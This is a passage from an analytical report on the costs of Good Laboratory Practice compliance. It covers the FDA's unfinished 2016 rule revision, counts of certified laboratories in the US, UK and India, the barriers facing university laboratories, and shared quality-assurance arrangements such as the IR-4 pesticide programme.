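The table covers only sponsors, which is a more serious limitation for anyone interested in laboratories. The economists assumed that test facilities would pass on all their additional costs. That is reasonable if every laboratory's costs rise by a similar amount per study, since they can then all raise their prices together. It fails when a small laboratory needs an extra $17,400 per study and its competitor needs $870. Sponsors would go to the competitor, and the small laboratory would have to absorb the loss or stop doing GLP work. The FDA's method could not show this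 because it treated all 300 laboratories as identical, each producing about 60 final reports a year.

The FDA admitted that it might have inadvertently left academic laboratories out of its cost estimate, because the official industry categories do not separate them from other organizations and they also do a lot of research outside GLP. It asked them to comment on how the rule would affect them. It also assumed that every laboratory would comply perfectly, so it included nothing for the cost of inspections and disqualification. A large CRO can probably survive a bad inspection, but a laboratory that does three GLP studies a year, all for one client, might not.

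### The objections, and ten years of delay

The FDA extended the comment period to January 2017. *Pharma Companies Take Issue With FDA Proposal to Overhaul Nonclinical Study Regulations* (Brennan, 2017) reported 175 published comments. In a presentation for toxicologists, the FDA (2017) counted 78 commenters and noted that submissions contained several comments each, so the two figures probably measure different things.

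Few of the companies objected to the idea of a quality system. Pfizer welcomed it and the effort to match the OECD principles more closely, though it thought the match was still incomplete. BIO (2017), the main trade association for American biotechnology companies, also supported a quality system but argued that the existing rules already provided one. Its main worry was that the proposal would divide the study director's control among managers, the sponsor, individual scientists and quality assurance units, making it hard to say who was accountable if something went wrong.

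Other objections concerned additional work. Bristol-Myers Squibb called the proposal "administratively and operationally burdensome". Novartis objected to a requirement that quality assurance staff review every standard operating procedure that applied to a study, even though they inspect only selected phases of it. The reviews would add hours to each study, and a laboratory with one part-time auditor would have less time to spare.

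Pfizer also questioned the phrase "accredited persons" in the section on animal welfare. Brennan reports that the company pointed out that only AAALAC International offers this kind of accreditation, and could not see why the regulations should require it. If the FDA did mean to require it, its cost estimate was too low. The FDA's economists had allowed each of 1,316 sponsors half an hour, five times a year, to record accreditation status, but had included nothing for obtaining accreditation. The requirement would have added another fixed cost for laboratories without accreditation and almost no cost for those that already had it.

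The dispute over which studies the proposal covered could have mattered more to small laboratories than any of this. Novartis was unsure whether range-finding studies, which are exempt under the existing rule, would now have to follow GLP. Celgene read the proposal as covering them, along with some screening tests in cells and studies of whether a drug works, and warned that the additional procedures could slow approvals. A laboratory without a GLP system can sell exempt studies to drug companies. If the FDA had brought those studies under GLP, the laboratory would have had to pay the fixed cost or lose those clients, and laboratories with enough work to spread the cost would have gained some clients.

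The organizations that Brennan names are mostly large drug manufacturers, along with trade associations and several contract laboratories. Because they run or commission so many studies, they had good reason to object to anything that added hours to each one, but much less reason to worry about fixed costs, which they can spread across all of them. The published objections are therefore a better guide to what the proposal would have done to large organizations than to small ones.

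The FDA never finalized the rule. According to the *Regulatory Agenda* (2025) of the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, the agency planned to withdraw the 2016 proposal and issue a new one at the same time. The new version would still require a modern quality system, and would offer certain people a hearing before the FDA disqualified them. The agenda listed the project as a long-term action, with a target date of August 2026.

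In August, Craven (2026) reported in *This Week at FDA* that the department's latest agenda again included a planned rule to require a modern quality system. As of early December 2026, the FDA does not appear to have published the new proposal or formally withdrawn the old one. American laboratories still work under the 1978 framework, and they have known for ten years that the FDA wants to add to it. A laboratory deciding whether to enter the market has to allow for a second round of SOPs and training a few years after the first.

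## Who carries out certified studies

If fixed compliance costs favour laboratories that run many studies, contract research organisations and large manufacturers should carry out most GLP studies, and universities only a few. Official lists of laboratories mostly support this, but they count facilities rather than studies, so a university laboratory that runs one study a year counts the same as a contractor that runs a thousand.

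The oldest usable count is American and comes from the FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations* (1984), a proposal to simplify the rules. The MHRA's *Laboratories that are members of the UK GLP Compliance Monitoring Programme* (2025) gives the name and address of every full member. A list from India's monitoring authority, NGCMA (2026), also shows which tests each laboratory is certified for. Neither list sorts laboratories by owner, so the British and Indian figures below are hand counts based on names and addresses.

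| | United States, 1984 | United Kingdom, August 2025 | India, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All facilities | 425 | 94 | 57 |
| University-run | 72 (17%) | 7 (7%) | 1 (2%) |
| Government-run | 14 (3%) | 2 (2%) | 5 (9%) |
| Companies and others | 339 (80%) | 85 (90%) | 51 (89%) |

Each column in the table is a different country with its own rules for getting on the list, so the table doesn't show a decline of universities over time.

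In 1984, five years after the rules took effect, the 339 American companies included 174 contractors (41% of all facilities) and 165 sponsors' laboratories (39%). The FDA updated its inventory of inspected laboratories every quarter to account for those that had started or stopped work on products it regulates, so most of the 72 university laboratories were probably still active. The FDA gave no figures for how many studies they ran.

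A recent count of American laboratories by type is hard to find. The FDA's public inspection dashboard leaves out non-clinical laboratories and refers users to a separate page, *Nonclinical Laboratories Inspected under Good Laboratory Practices*. The agency also once kept a list of university laboratories, and the archived version, *List of University Labs* (2006), covers inspections since fiscal year 1990.

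Even a complete list of inspected laboratories would not reliably show who is active now. The FDA carried out 29 non-clinical inspections in fiscal year 2022, 28 in 2023 and 37 in 2024. At an average of about 31 a year, the agency would need almost ten years to visit each of the 300 laboratories it assumes in its paperwork estimates. A laboratory could do GLP work for years before it appeared on the list, or stay on it long after it had stopped.

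The paperwork estimates assume 400 laboratories in 1998 and 300 now, down from 425 in 1984, which hints at consolidation. But the assumed figures are round numbers, and they don't show which kinds of laboratory disappeared.

### The university and government laboratories

The seven British university facilities are:

- ARCTEC, at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine
- the Liverpool Insect Testing Establishment, at the Liverpool School of Tropical Medicine
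- the Institute of Aquaculture, at the University of Stirling
- the Royal Veterinary College
- the Barcroft Centre, at the University of Cambridge
- the Translational Biomedical Research Centre, at the University of Bristol
- the University of Aberdeen's GLP test facility

The MHRA's list doesn't show what each facility tests, but most of the names and addresses suggest it, though Aberdeen's name does not. The London and Liverpool facilities test products against insects and similar pests. Stirling's is a marine laboratory on the Kintyre coast, and Bristol's is on the university's veterinary campus. The Barcroft Centre is part of Cambridge's biomedical services department, which looks after research animals. Few drug companies keep a mosquito colony or tanks of sea fish, so several of these universities probably offer services that sponsors would struggle to find elsewhere, as Kentucky did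 with drug delivery into the brain.

India's only university facility, the Centre for Toxicology and Developmental Research at Sri Ramachandra University in Chennai, is certified for ordinary toxicology, such as repeated-dose studies, skin and eye irritation, and tests for genetic damage, mostly in rats, mice, rabbits and guinea pigs. Many of the CROs on the same list sell the same tests.

A looser definition would raise the British count to eight by including Analytical Services International, a limited company with its address at St George's, University of London. Other companies rent space on university science parks, but that doesn't make them university laboratories. The MHRA has since published a newer list, so some entries may have changed.

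The Indian total is uncertain because five of the 57 entries had certificates that were past their end dates when NGCMA updated the list. Another laboratory, Vipragen Biosciences, had its certificate forcibly withdrawn in October 2023. The High Court of Karnataka then kept the certificate in force while it considered the company's challenge, and the list now shows the old certificate and a new one under a single number.

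India's government has tried to bring more public institutes into the programme. By March 2020 three had applied: the Institute of Pesticide Formulation Technology, the Vector Control Research Centre and the National Institute of Malaria Research. Only the first two are on the 2026 list. A state pharmaceutical institute in Mohali was certified in 2020 but is not on the 2026 list. These institutes had official encouragement and free advice, so their mixed record suggests that willingness alone is not enough to gain or keep certification, although the list does not record why an institute is absent.

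### India's survey of its own laboratories

NGCMA's *Impact Analysis of National GLP Program* is the most detailed public account of how certified work is divided between contractors and manufacturers. For this analysis, the Quality Council of India, a non-profit body set up by the government, sent a web questionnaire to all 50 certified facilities in April 2020. All of them replied, though some withheld figures that were confidential or unavailable. The Council also held six regional meetings and heard from 14 sponsors. Because the Council helps NGCMA manage GLP inspections under an agreement, it was assessing a programme it helps to run, and the laboratories had some reason to answer favourably.

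Of the 50 facilities, 24 worked only as CROs, 12 tested only products of their parent or associated companies, and 14 did both. Among those 14, in-house work ranged from 2% to 95% of studies. In total, 38 facilities sold studies to outsiders and 26 did at least some in-house work.

The money was much less evenly divided. The facilities ran 12,808 GLP studies in the financial year 2018–19, worth INR 1,465 crore (14.65 billion rupees, or about $210 million at 70 rupees to the dollar). CROs accounted for 92% of the value and in-house laboratories for 8%. Companies don't normally invoice themselves, so the in-house figure must be an estimate, and NGCMA doesn't explain how it was made. It is also unclear how the Council divided up the mixed facilities. But even if the in-house studies were worth twice the estimate, the CROs' share would still be about 85%.

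Counting studies instead of facilities would not solve the problem, because study prices differ so much. NGCMA's summary attributes about 70% of studies to pharmaceuticals and 15% to pesticides, but 66% of the value to pesticides and 22% to pharmaceuticals. By these figures, the average pesticide study was worth 14 times as much as the average pharmaceutical one. A later passage appears to reverse the shares of studies, with pesticides at 70%, which would make the average pharmaceutical study worth about 1.6 times as much as the average pesticide one. One of the two passages must be wrong, so neither ratio is reliable.

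The 50 facilities ran an average of 256 studies a year each, more than four times the FDA's assumption for an American laboratory. Together they employed about 3,000 people, of whom 24% were study directors and 8% worked in quality assurance. That is roughly five quality assurance staff per facility, or one for every 53 studies a year. At this scale, independent quality assurance is a significant but manageable cost.

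According to NGCMA, 36 of the facilities reported investing a total of INR 450 crore initially and another INR 1,144 crore after they adopted GLP. This averages about INR 12.5 crore ($1.8 million) per facility initially and INR 32 crore ($4.5 million) afterward.

The later sum covers more than GLP compliance. It includes maintenance as well as upgrades, and the number of GLP studies in India tripled between 2011 and 2018, so much of the money probably paid for extra capacity. It also apparently adds rupees from different years without adjusting for inflation. Kentucky's $623,000 is a better guide to the cost of compliance alone, since Kentucky tried to isolate that cost. The Indian figure is more useful as a guide to the cost of building and running a whole regulated testing business. A laboratory would have to pay most of that cost under any quality standard.

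The survey covered only certified laboratories, which is its biggest limitation for studying exclusion. A laboratory that had decided it couldn't afford GLP would not have received the questionnaire.

### The companies behind the entries

The British list includes several companies more than once. Labcorp has four entries, BioReliance has three, and Agrochemex, Battelle, Eurofins, RSK ADAS, Sartorius and SGS have two each. These eight names account for 19 of the 94 entries, so the list contains at most 83 separate organizations. Labcorp and Charles River, which has one entry near Edinburgh, are American companies and among the largest CROs in the world. The MHRA's list doesn't show their share of the British market, because it gives no revenue or staff numbers. It also leaves out each member's fee category, which would be a rough guide to size.

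Some members are manufacturers, including Bayer, Syngenta, Nufarm, Norbrook and Rentokil. The list does not show whether they test only for themselves or also sell testing to others.

In India, reorganizations and takeovers make the count harder to interpret. Three entries on the 2026 list share an address in Bengaluru: two Eurofins Advinus companies and Adgyl Lifesciences, whose quality manager has a Eurofins email address. In 2019, Eurofins Advinus Limited took part in the consultations for NGCMA's survey as a single company. If one facility became three, the split accounts for two of the seven entries India has added since 2020. A takeover can also reduce competition without removing an entry. Intox, a toxicology laboratory near Pune, still has its own number, but its manager's email address is at Aragen, another Indian contract research company.

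Some very small businesses can evidently afford GLP if they do one narrow job within a larger study. Members of the British programme include Quantics Consulting and Inferstats Consulting, which are statistics firms, and Roger Alison Ltd, which carries one person's name. They are probably members because the MHRA usually expects a contractor that does only part of a regulatory study to join the programme too. A statistics firm needs SOPs, validated software, an archive and independent quality assurance, but it doesn't need animal rooms or storage for test substances.

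### How much of this is due to compliance costs

Contract testing was already highly concentrated in the US before GLP existed, with Industrial Bio-Test alone running more than a third of the tests in private laboratories. Compliance costs may have helped to preserve this concentration, but they can't have been its original cause, so the Indian figures don't show that GLP created the CROs' dominance.

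The need for animal facilities is probably a bigger reason to outsource. India's list offers a rough test of this. Seven of its facilities belong to, or share an address with, pesticide manufacturers and have certification only for chemical work, mainly measuring the properties of a product and analysing the composition of five production batches. They are:

- Gharda Chemicals
- PI Industries
- Syngenta Biosciences
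- Meghmani Organics
- NACL Industries
- the research centre of Crystal Crop Protection
- Sanskriti Research Foundation, at the address of Insecticides India

All seven companies have paid the fixed cost of GLP. None is certified for any animal tests, although pesticide regulators also want toxicity data. Presumably the companies buy animal studies from CROs or have a parent company abroad do them. GLP compliance is cheaper for a chemistry laboratory than for a toxicology laboratory, so the comparison is imperfect. But if the cost of a quality system were the main obstacle, companies that had already paid for one would be more likely to extend it to animal studies.

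Pesticides also require an unusually wide range of tests. Palamur Biosciences, a CRO in Telangana, lists honey bees, earthworms, mallard ducks, quail, silkworms, algae and water fleas among its test organisms, as well as rodents. A manufacturer with one new product every few years would have little reason to keep ducks for a single study. A CRO can keep them because many sponsors need the same test, and it would have this advantage even without GLP.

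The same is true of expensive rooms and equipment, which cost nearly as much when they stand empty. A company that runs four 90-day rat studies a year in a facility with space for twelve still pays for the unused space. In NGCMA's survey, the 12 purely in-house laboratories were fully occupied with their own companies' work and couldn't take outside studies. Many of the 14 mixed laboratories, which do both in-house and outside work, were presumably filling gaps in their own schedules, and NGCMA says this helps them use their resources better. These two groups make up half of India's certified facilities, so many manufacturers find a GLP laboratory worth having when they can keep it busy.

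The need for specialist staff is another reason. India has no institutes that train people specifically for GLP work, so laboratories recruit juniors from veterinary and pharmaceutical colleges and hire experienced scientists from one another. This favours places that already have many laboratories. Maharashtra, Gujarat and Karnataka had 26 of the 50 facilities in 2020, and NGCMA links this cluster to the number of drug companies and national laboratories there. GLP accounts for part of the staffing problem, because study directors and auditors need to know its rules, but sponsors would need good pathologists even without it.

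The explanation that sponsors have closed their own laboratories to save money is the hardest to test with these lists. The British list offers some evidence for it, since Scymaris works from the Brixham Laboratory in Devon and Gentronix from Alderley Park in Cheshire, both former sites of the drug company AstraZeneca. A large drug company could easily have spread the cost of a quality system over its many studies, so GLP is unlikely to be its main reason for giving up a site. Two examples don't establish a trend, however, and the FDA has published no later equivalent of its 1984 count to show how many sponsors' laboratories have closed.

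India's growth also suggests that demand matters more than the cost of compliance. The number of certified facilities rose from 4 in 2004 to 15 in 2010, then to 50 by April 2020. The turning point was March 2011, when India joined the OECD's system for mutual acceptance of data. Before then, a laboratory that wanted foreign clients had to seek certification from the authorities in countries such as the Netherlands or Germany, which was expensive, and its data was still accepted in only a few places. Joining therefore made certification somewhat cheaper as well as more valuable. Laboratories still needed the same quality assurance staff and archives, yet the number willing to pay for them more than tripled. By 2020 they had sponsors in 48 countries, who accounted for at least half of their studies.

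Compliance costs are still part of the explanation, and some laboratories have paid more than they needed to. In its 1984 proposal, the FDA said that people had misread the definition of a quality assurance unit as requiring permanent staff with no other duties. The drug industry's trade association had also petitioned in 1981 for less frequent inspections of routine, repetitive work, but the FDA refused to change the rule because it said the rule already allowed this. A large company that misunderstands the rule wastes some of its auditors' time, but a laboratory with five scientists may conclude that it has to hire a sixth person for quality assurance and decide not to do certified studies at all.

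A fairer test of GLP's effect on outsourcing would compare how often the same sponsors outsource GLP and non-GLP animal studies. If a drug company outsources its exploratory rat studies almost as often as its regulatory ones, GLP can't be the main reason it outsources. None of the official lists covers non-GLP work. NGCMA's survey does, but only to compare growth rates. It gives conflicting figures for non-GLP studies, a fall of 4.1% a year between 2011 and 2018 and a rise of 1.5% a year over the decade.

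On the available evidence, economies of scale in animals, rooms and specialists would probably have given CROs most of the market even without GLP, and GLP has added to their lead. Compliance costs matter most for laboratories that already have the animals and expertise but would run only a few regulatory studies a year, as many university laboratories would. Seven British universities have nevertheless joined the programme. They make up 7% of its facilities but probably do a smaller share of the work, since most other members probably run more studies.

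## Why university laboratories are rare, and how some take part

A professor who discovers a possible drug needs safety data before anyone can test it in people, and a university with its own GLP laboratory can produce that data without waiting for a company to take an interest. *A roadmap for academic health centers to establish good laboratory practice-compliant infrastructure* (2012), published in *Academic Medicine*, argues that such laboratories help medical schools and their hospitals stay competitive in research and move their own discoveries into first human trials. Few universities have one, and lack of money is only part of the reason.

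### Barriers that more money would remove

A university group may run one regulatory study and then spend four years on other work, but it would need quality assurance staff, standard operating procedures and an archive throughout.

Research grants seldom help pay for a quality officer, because a grant typically covers the people, animals and materials of one project, and the officer serves every project in the building. Universities recover shared expenses like this through indirect costs, a percentage added to a grant's direct costs, and funders often cap the percentage. In IR-4, a US programme that tests pesticides on minor crops through universities, the cap was zero until about 2022. According to *NRSP4*, a project plan in NIMSS, the national database of multistate agricultural research, the law then changed to allow 10%, which used up about half of a $3.1 million budget increase. Universities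 had presumably absorbed those costs until then.

Grants also end too early to cover record-keeping. The laboratory may have to keep a study's records for five years after the sponsor submits the study, and by then a three-year grant has run out and the group may have moved.

### Barriers that more money would not remove

Students and postdoctoral researchers do much of the practical work in a university, and they leave every few years. This turnover adds to the cost of training and breaks continuity. If an inspector asks in 2031 why someone crossed out a rat's weight in 2027, that person has probably left. The records therefore have to contain the explanation, but the people writing them are often the least experienced in the laboratory.

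Academic careers depend on publications, and GLP studies produce few. A standard 90-day rat study follows a set guideline and often produces the expected results, which the sponsor may want to keep confidential. NIMSS's *SAES-422 Multistate Research Activity Accomplishments Report* for IR-4, from spring 2026, counts 346 trials that measured pesticide residues on food crops, work that has to follow GLP. Of the seven publications it lists, one is about measuring residues, five concern pest control or crops' tolerance of treatments, and one is a magazine article. The list may be incomplete, but it suggests that a young scientist who spent the year on residue trials would have had few publications to show a hiring committee.

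Professors are also used to running their laboratories as they like. A good academic scientist changes the plan when something interesting turns up partway through a study. Under GLP that change needs paperwork, and someone outside the study will check it. The FDA said in 1979 that the quality assurance unit must report to a level of management with the authority to correct the problems it finds. In a company this might be a vice-president, but a university's head of department may have no real power to make a tenured professor recalibrate a balance. The university therefore first has to decide who counts as management.

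Experience with GLP is also scarce in universities. Pathologists, who examine the tissues at the end of an animal study, typically first encounter GLP procedures outside academia. The rules are hard to apply to their work, which consists largely of judgements. In its 1987 rule, the FDA explained that only the signed and dated report counts as raw data, because a pathologist's working notes change as the diagnosis takes shape. A university pathologist who didn't know this might revise a signed report as casually as a draft. When the FDA first explained its rules, at briefings in May 1979, only 19 of the about 246 laboratories represented belonged to universities.

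The last barrier is liability. An error in a journal article usually just embarrasses the university, but an error in a safety study can delay a sponsor's product or help a dangerous one reach the market, and the sponsor might then sue. Contracts and insurance can cover part of this risk, but they can't restore a laboratory's reputation after the FDA has disqualified it. A university's lawyers could reasonably decide that the fee for one study a year doesn't justify the risk.

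Nobody seems to have measured how much each barrier matters. The cultural problems did not prevent compliance at the University of Kentucky, which had willing clients and help from the dean's office, and staff at the German Mouse Clinic came to accept audits under the clinic's looser standard. These cases suggest that cultural problems are a smaller obstacle than a lack of money and demand, but institutions that try and give up rarely publish accounts of their attempts.

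The roadmap recommends that a medical school wanting to go ahead assess its needs, carry out a gap analysis and choose a compliance model before the research starts. The needs assessment should come first, because a university that skips it may build a quality system for studies that nobody on campus intends to run. Another option is a "GLP-like" system, which adopts much of the documentation and checking without claiming full compliance. This is cheaper, suits exploratory work and gives staff some practice, but the main safety studies behind a human trial need full compliance.

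### The same standard for everyone

In 1979, the FDA told universities that all laboratories must comply to the same degree, because decisions about product safety are equally important no matter who did the study.

There is a good case for holding small laboratories to the same standard as large ones. If a laboratory misses the tumours in a rat study, the risk to patients who later take the drug is the same whatever the laboratory's size. A lighter standard could also let sponsors with doubtful products choose the laboratories with the fewest checks, and large CROs might set up small affiliates to qualify for it. An exemption might not help universities much either, because sponsors that sell abroad would probably still choose a compliant laboratory.

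One argument against holding every laboratory to the same rule is that compliance costs a small one far more per study. A contractor the size of Industrial Bio-Test can also spoil thousands of studies, whereas a small university laboratory can spoil only a few a year, so a regulator with few inspectors has some reason to require more extensive permanent compliance systems at the large laboratory. Excluding small laboratories can also harm safety. If the only group that knows how to do a particular test cannot afford to comply, the regulator may get a worse test or none.

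The two positions can be reconciled in practice. The argument for equality is strongest for the individual study, which should have complete records, one person responsible for it and an independent check. It is much weaker for how the laboratory is organized, such as whether the person who does the check has a permanent post. A regulator can therefore apply the same standard to every study and let laboratories meet it in cheaper ways. The FDA moved in that direction in the 1980s.

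### What the FDA changed between 1984 and 1987

By the end of fiscal year 1982, the FDA had evaluated reports of 710 laboratory inspections. According to its 1984 proposal, 72% showed few or no substantial departures from the rules, 23% showed minor to significant departures that laboratories could correct voluntarily, and 4% showed major ones that they had to correct by a deadline. The FDA concluded that it could safely simplify the rules, and a task team recommended changes to 36 provisions.

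The most important change for small laboratories was to the rules on quality assurance staff. The 1987 final rule removed a phrase that laboratories had misread as requiring permanent staff, and the FDA explained that a trained person who works on one study may check any study they are not involved in. The agency said it had always known that many small laboratories could not afford a permanently staffed unit.

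Two toxicologists in the same department who each direct one study a year can check each other's studies, as long as both have suitable training and neither works on the study they check. The department then pays for a course and some of their time instead of a full salary. The FDA had already accepted in 1979 that a research pharmacologist could head the quality assurance unit and that a statistician could belong to it.

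Four comments on the proposal strongly objected that the change implied quality assurance needs no special training or experience. Others argued that people should not monitor studies similar to their own work. The FDA answered that it still expected well-qualified staff, and that separating the roles study by study was enough to let them speak candidly. This seems too optimistic for some universities. Two colleagues who check each other every year have a reason to be gentle, and a junior lecturer may hesitate to report a fault in the work of someone who will vote on her promotion. An occasional outside audit would be a sensible addition.

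The FDA made a number of smaller cuts:

- Quality staff no longer had to inspect long studies every three months. They could set their own schedule, provided that they inspected every study at least once while it was under way and covered all phases across a series of studies.
- The list of items in a protocol fell from 16 to 12. Laboratories no longer had to justify their choice of animal or state the planned start and end dates, which had required a formal amendment whenever the timetable slipped.
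- One protocol could cover several experiments on the same substance, or the same test on several substances.
- Laboratories needed separate areas for sick animals only where appropriate, and could throw away blood, urine and similar samples after evaluating them.
- Sponsors could wait for the first toxicity results before fully characterizing a compound. The FDA had heard that characterization cost far more than the first safety studies, and many compounds fail at that stage.

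Some commenters asked the FDA to let quality staff inspect only a sample of short, repetitive studies, but it required them to inspect every study. The FDA also dropped its plan to end routine status reports to management, after commenters persuaded it that managers need them to see that quality assurance is working.

In 1984 the FDA expected the proposal to save $12.9 million a year on quality assurance, $6.2 million on protocols and $5.6 million on test substances. The total, $24.7 million, is about $52,000 for each of the 475 American and foreign laboratories on its list. The FDA called its estimates imprecise, and the actual savings were probably lower because the status reports stayed. The savings were also uneven. Most of the smaller cuts save a little on each study, so busy laboratories benefited most from them, while the clarification about quality staff could save a small laboratory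 an entire salary.

The FDA didn't estimate the savings by size of laboratory. It said the effect on small laboratories would not be significant, since toxicology was only a small part of many laboratories' work. That is a fair reason to think GLP would not bankrupt them, but a laboratory that does little toxicology can also easily stop doing it.

The FDA received 33 comments, including 19 from manufacturers and eight from testing or consulting laboratories. It did not identify any as coming from a university. Eight of the comments warned that laboratories also subject to the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) stricter rules would gain nothing until the EPA made similar changes. The EPA revised its standards two years later.

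### Sharing or hiring quality staff

A central campus office lets several research groups share quality staff. The University of Maryland School of Medicine's *About GLP* describes an office that is independent of the laboratories it serves. It helps them write SOPs, stores these in a single document system, and keeps the master schedule and equipment records. It also trains staff, inspects studies, checks reports against the raw data and archives the material afterwards. The University of Georgia's *Quality Assurance* unit offers information and training on FDA and EPA rules. Training is easy to share because one course can serve a whole campus, but someone still has to inspect each study.

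The saving depends on how many groups use the office. Suppose it costs $300,000 a year. If ten groups each run two studies a year, the cost is $15,000 per study, but if only two groups do, it is $75,000. The university then has to cover the difference or charge prices that drive its few users away. The groups also still need someone to check their results, because Maryland's auditors look at the raw data only after a study has been through internal quality control. And the office's staff, who work for the university, may find it awkward to criticize a professor who brings in a lot of money.

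A contract quality assurance unit is an outside firm or consultant that does the checks for a fee. It suits a university with one or two studies a year, which then pays nothing for quality assurance between studies, though it still has to maintain its SOPs, equipment and archive. *Audit of QA*, a British checklist, shows what the arrangement has to include. It covers whether quality staff can see the study plans, SOPs and master schedule, whether they inspect all final reports and report their findings promptly in writing, and whether the laboratory then corrects the problems in good time.

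A competent contractor can do its share of this in a limited number of days. It has less control over what happens afterwards, because it visits only occasionally and has no authority over the staff. Also, if the animals are due for postmortem on Tuesday and the auditor isn't available until Thursday, nobody independent sees the most important day of the study. A laboratory can reduce this risk by booking the auditor before it sets the dates, but biological experiments don't always run on schedule.

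### Leaving the checks to the sponsor

The FDA's 1979 answers describe an arrangement, "Case II", in which a laboratory has no quality assurance unit and the sponsor does all the quality assurance. For a university working with a large drug company, this is the cheapest route into a full study, because the company already employs auditors and one more study adds little to their workload. The company can often keep the archive too. When the head of a contract pathology laboratory asked whether he needed his own quality unit and archive, the FDA said that either he or the sponsor must have a unit, and that he, the sponsor or a separate commercial facility could store the material.

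The university still needs SOPs, trained staff, suitable equipment and, unless the sponsor or another laboratory supplies one, a study director. It also depends on the sponsor for quality assurance. A small biotechnology company may have no auditors to lend, and a university with three sponsors may face three sets of procedures. If a sponsor drops the product halfway through, the university loses both its income from the study and its quality assurance.

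Case II raises a reasonable worry about independence, since the company that hopes for a clean result also checks the work. This conflict of interest isn't new, though, because companies may already test their own products in their own laboratories, with their own quality staff. A more practical doubt is that the rule's 1987 text says a testing facility "shall have a quality assurance unit", which seems at odds with the 1979 answer. The FDA still publishes that answer as guidance, but a cautious sponsor would ask the agency about its own arrangement before relying on it. In Britain, the laboratory would normally have to join the monitoring programme whoever did the checks.

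### Taking on one part of a study

A university doesn't have to bring all its laboratories up to the standard. The FDA said in 1979 that an analytical laboratory supporting a safety study must comply only to the extent that it provides data for that study. The rules cover only the procedures, staff and parts of the laboratory involved, and an inspector would look only at those. They don't apply to a basic research division that provides no services to the safety-testing unit. A university can therefore have a single facility certified, as the seven British universities in the monitoring programme appear to have done.

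The university can reduce its role further by doing only one phase of the study, such as the tissue analysis. In an example from the same answers, one company implants a test material in animals, recovers the tissues and sends them to a second company for analysis. The second company appoints the study director. The first needs only a scientist in charge of the animal work, whose report is included in the final one. A university in the first company's role avoids responsibility for the overall study, and one that did only the chemical analysis would not need animal rooms.

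This works well for a self-contained unit with its own instruments, but boundaries are hard to maintain on a campus. A freezer that the certified unit borrows from the department next door needs records, and if the unit stores data on the university's central computer service, that service's procedures become relevant too. Splitting a study between two laboratories also gives the study director more to coordinate. A sponsor may prefer to pay a little more for a CRO that does everything, unless the university offers something the CRO can't.

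The remaining option is to leave one phase outside GLP and say so. The OECD principles require the final report to indicate how far the study complied, and in the US the sponsor's compliance statement must disclose departures that ran throughout a study. This option spares the university most of the compliance cost, so it is attractive for a rare measurement that no compliant laboratory can perform. In Britain, the MHRA usually expects even a contractor that does one phase to join its programme, so a sponsor would be wise to notify the authority before the work starts and explain why no member can do it. The risk is that the phase turns out to be central to the safety decision, because a missing quality check is much harder to excuse in the measurement that sets the safe dose than in a supplementary one.

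### IR-4, a shared system for pesticide trials

IR-4 has made GLP work routine at universities across the United States. Congress created it in 1963 because pesticide companies had little reason to pay for tests on crops such as cranberries, hops and dill, where sales would be small. Before the EPA sets a tolerance, the legal limit for pesticide residues on food, it needs to know how much of the pesticide remains on the harvested crop, and the studies that measure this must follow GLP. *Minor Crop Pest Management Program Interregional Research Project #4 (IR-4)*, a page from NIFA, which provides most of the money, describes a network of universities, federal agencies, growers and companies.

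The IR-4 process starts when a grower, researcher or anyone else outside the pesticide companies asks for help with a pest. Workshops then choose the most urgent requests. Headquarters staff at North Carolina State University agree on the data requirements with the EPA and the manufacturer and help write the protocol. Field research directors conduct the trials at sites belonging to land-grant universities, which are state universities with a public mission in agriculture, according to the University of California's agriculture division (UC ANR, 2025). An analytical laboratory measures the residues, IR-4's own quality assurance unit audits the draft report, and IR-4 submits the data to the EPA. An earlier NIMSS report lists 27 draft reports sent for audit. Selected projects start in the next growing season and should finish within 30 months, according to Michigan State University's *The 2025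 IR-4 Food Use Workshop prioritizes new solutions*.

IR-4's direct funding comes to nearly $20 million a year:

| Source | Approximate amount per year |
|---|---|
| Federal grant through NIFA | $15.0 million |
| Agricultural Research Service, for its own scientists' work with IR-4 | $3.1 million |
| Growers and industry | $1.25 million |
| State agricultural experiment stations | $0.48 million |

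The programme also receives about $15 million in kind, including free office and laboratory space at universities, EPA fee waivers, test products and land. Without this help, it would need far more cash to do the same work.

The 346 residue trials in the spring 2026 report contributed to 37 studies, or about nine trials per study. Friends of IR-4's *IR-4 Funding Needs Breakdown* (2025) puts the cost of a study at about $250,000, or roughly $27,000 per trial. The group is asking for more money for IR-4, but its figure looks plausible. NIMSS estimates that Canada's contribution of about 20 trials saves American taxpayers $0.5 million a year, or $25,000 per trial.

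Of the $2 million that the supporters requested for eight new studies, $300,000 would pay for study management and quality assurance. That is $37,500 per study, or 15% of the cost, and quality assurance alone would cost less. At that rate, management and quality assurance for all 37 studies would cost about $1.4 million. IR-4 has residue field sites in at least 22 places, counting state and federal sites separately. If each hired its own quality officer at a hypothetical $100,000 a year, the total would be $2.2 million, and many of the sites would not have enough work for a full-time officer. Central quality assurance works well here because the trials are similar enough for national SOPs to serve many sites, so universities whose studies had little in common would save less.

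Cutting the small part of the budget that pays for quality assurance could make the rest of the spending useless for regulation. In fiscal year 2024, the Agricultural Research Service, the US Department of Agriculture's research agency, redirected money that had paid for quality checks at its field sites. Friends of IR-4 warned that IR-4 could not submit data from those sites to the EPA without the checks, and asked for about $100,000 to pay for them. A later agreement provides $77,520 for quality assurance from September 2025 to September 2027. This is about $39,000 a year, or just over 1% of what the agency spends on its IR-4 work.

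By spring 2026, IR-4 had bigger problems than quality assurance. According to NIMSS, these included delayed funding, disruption from a federal shutdown, staff shortages at the EPA and a shrinking backlog in the analytical laboratories. IR-4 moved $178,890 from other projects to meet its obligations to contract laboratories, and paused its work on combined pest control methods. It submitted nine petitions for new tolerances, compared with an average of 18 a year from 2020 to 2023. The EPA established only three new tolerances from IR-4's data, compared with an average of 282. The two figures may not count tolerances in quite the same way, but the fall is still very large. The staff shortages and the shutdown probably explain much of it, since the universities were still running hundreds of trials.

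In September 2026, the Department of Agriculture (USDA) announced another $10 million over five years for IR-4 to produce residue data for international food standards (Martin, 2026, *New USDA Funding Boosts Specialty Crop Trade*). IR-4's main grant has not grown, however. USDA budget figures show $15.0 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026 and the same request for 2027. The 2027 request would also eliminate the $265 million that the government gives state agricultural experiment stations under the Hatch Act. Those stations host IR-4's field sites and laboratories, and the Hatch money funds their cash contribution to its headquarters. If Congress accepted that cut, IR-4 could keep its own grant and still lose some of the university sites where it runs its trials.

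## What regulators do with studies from uncertified laboratories

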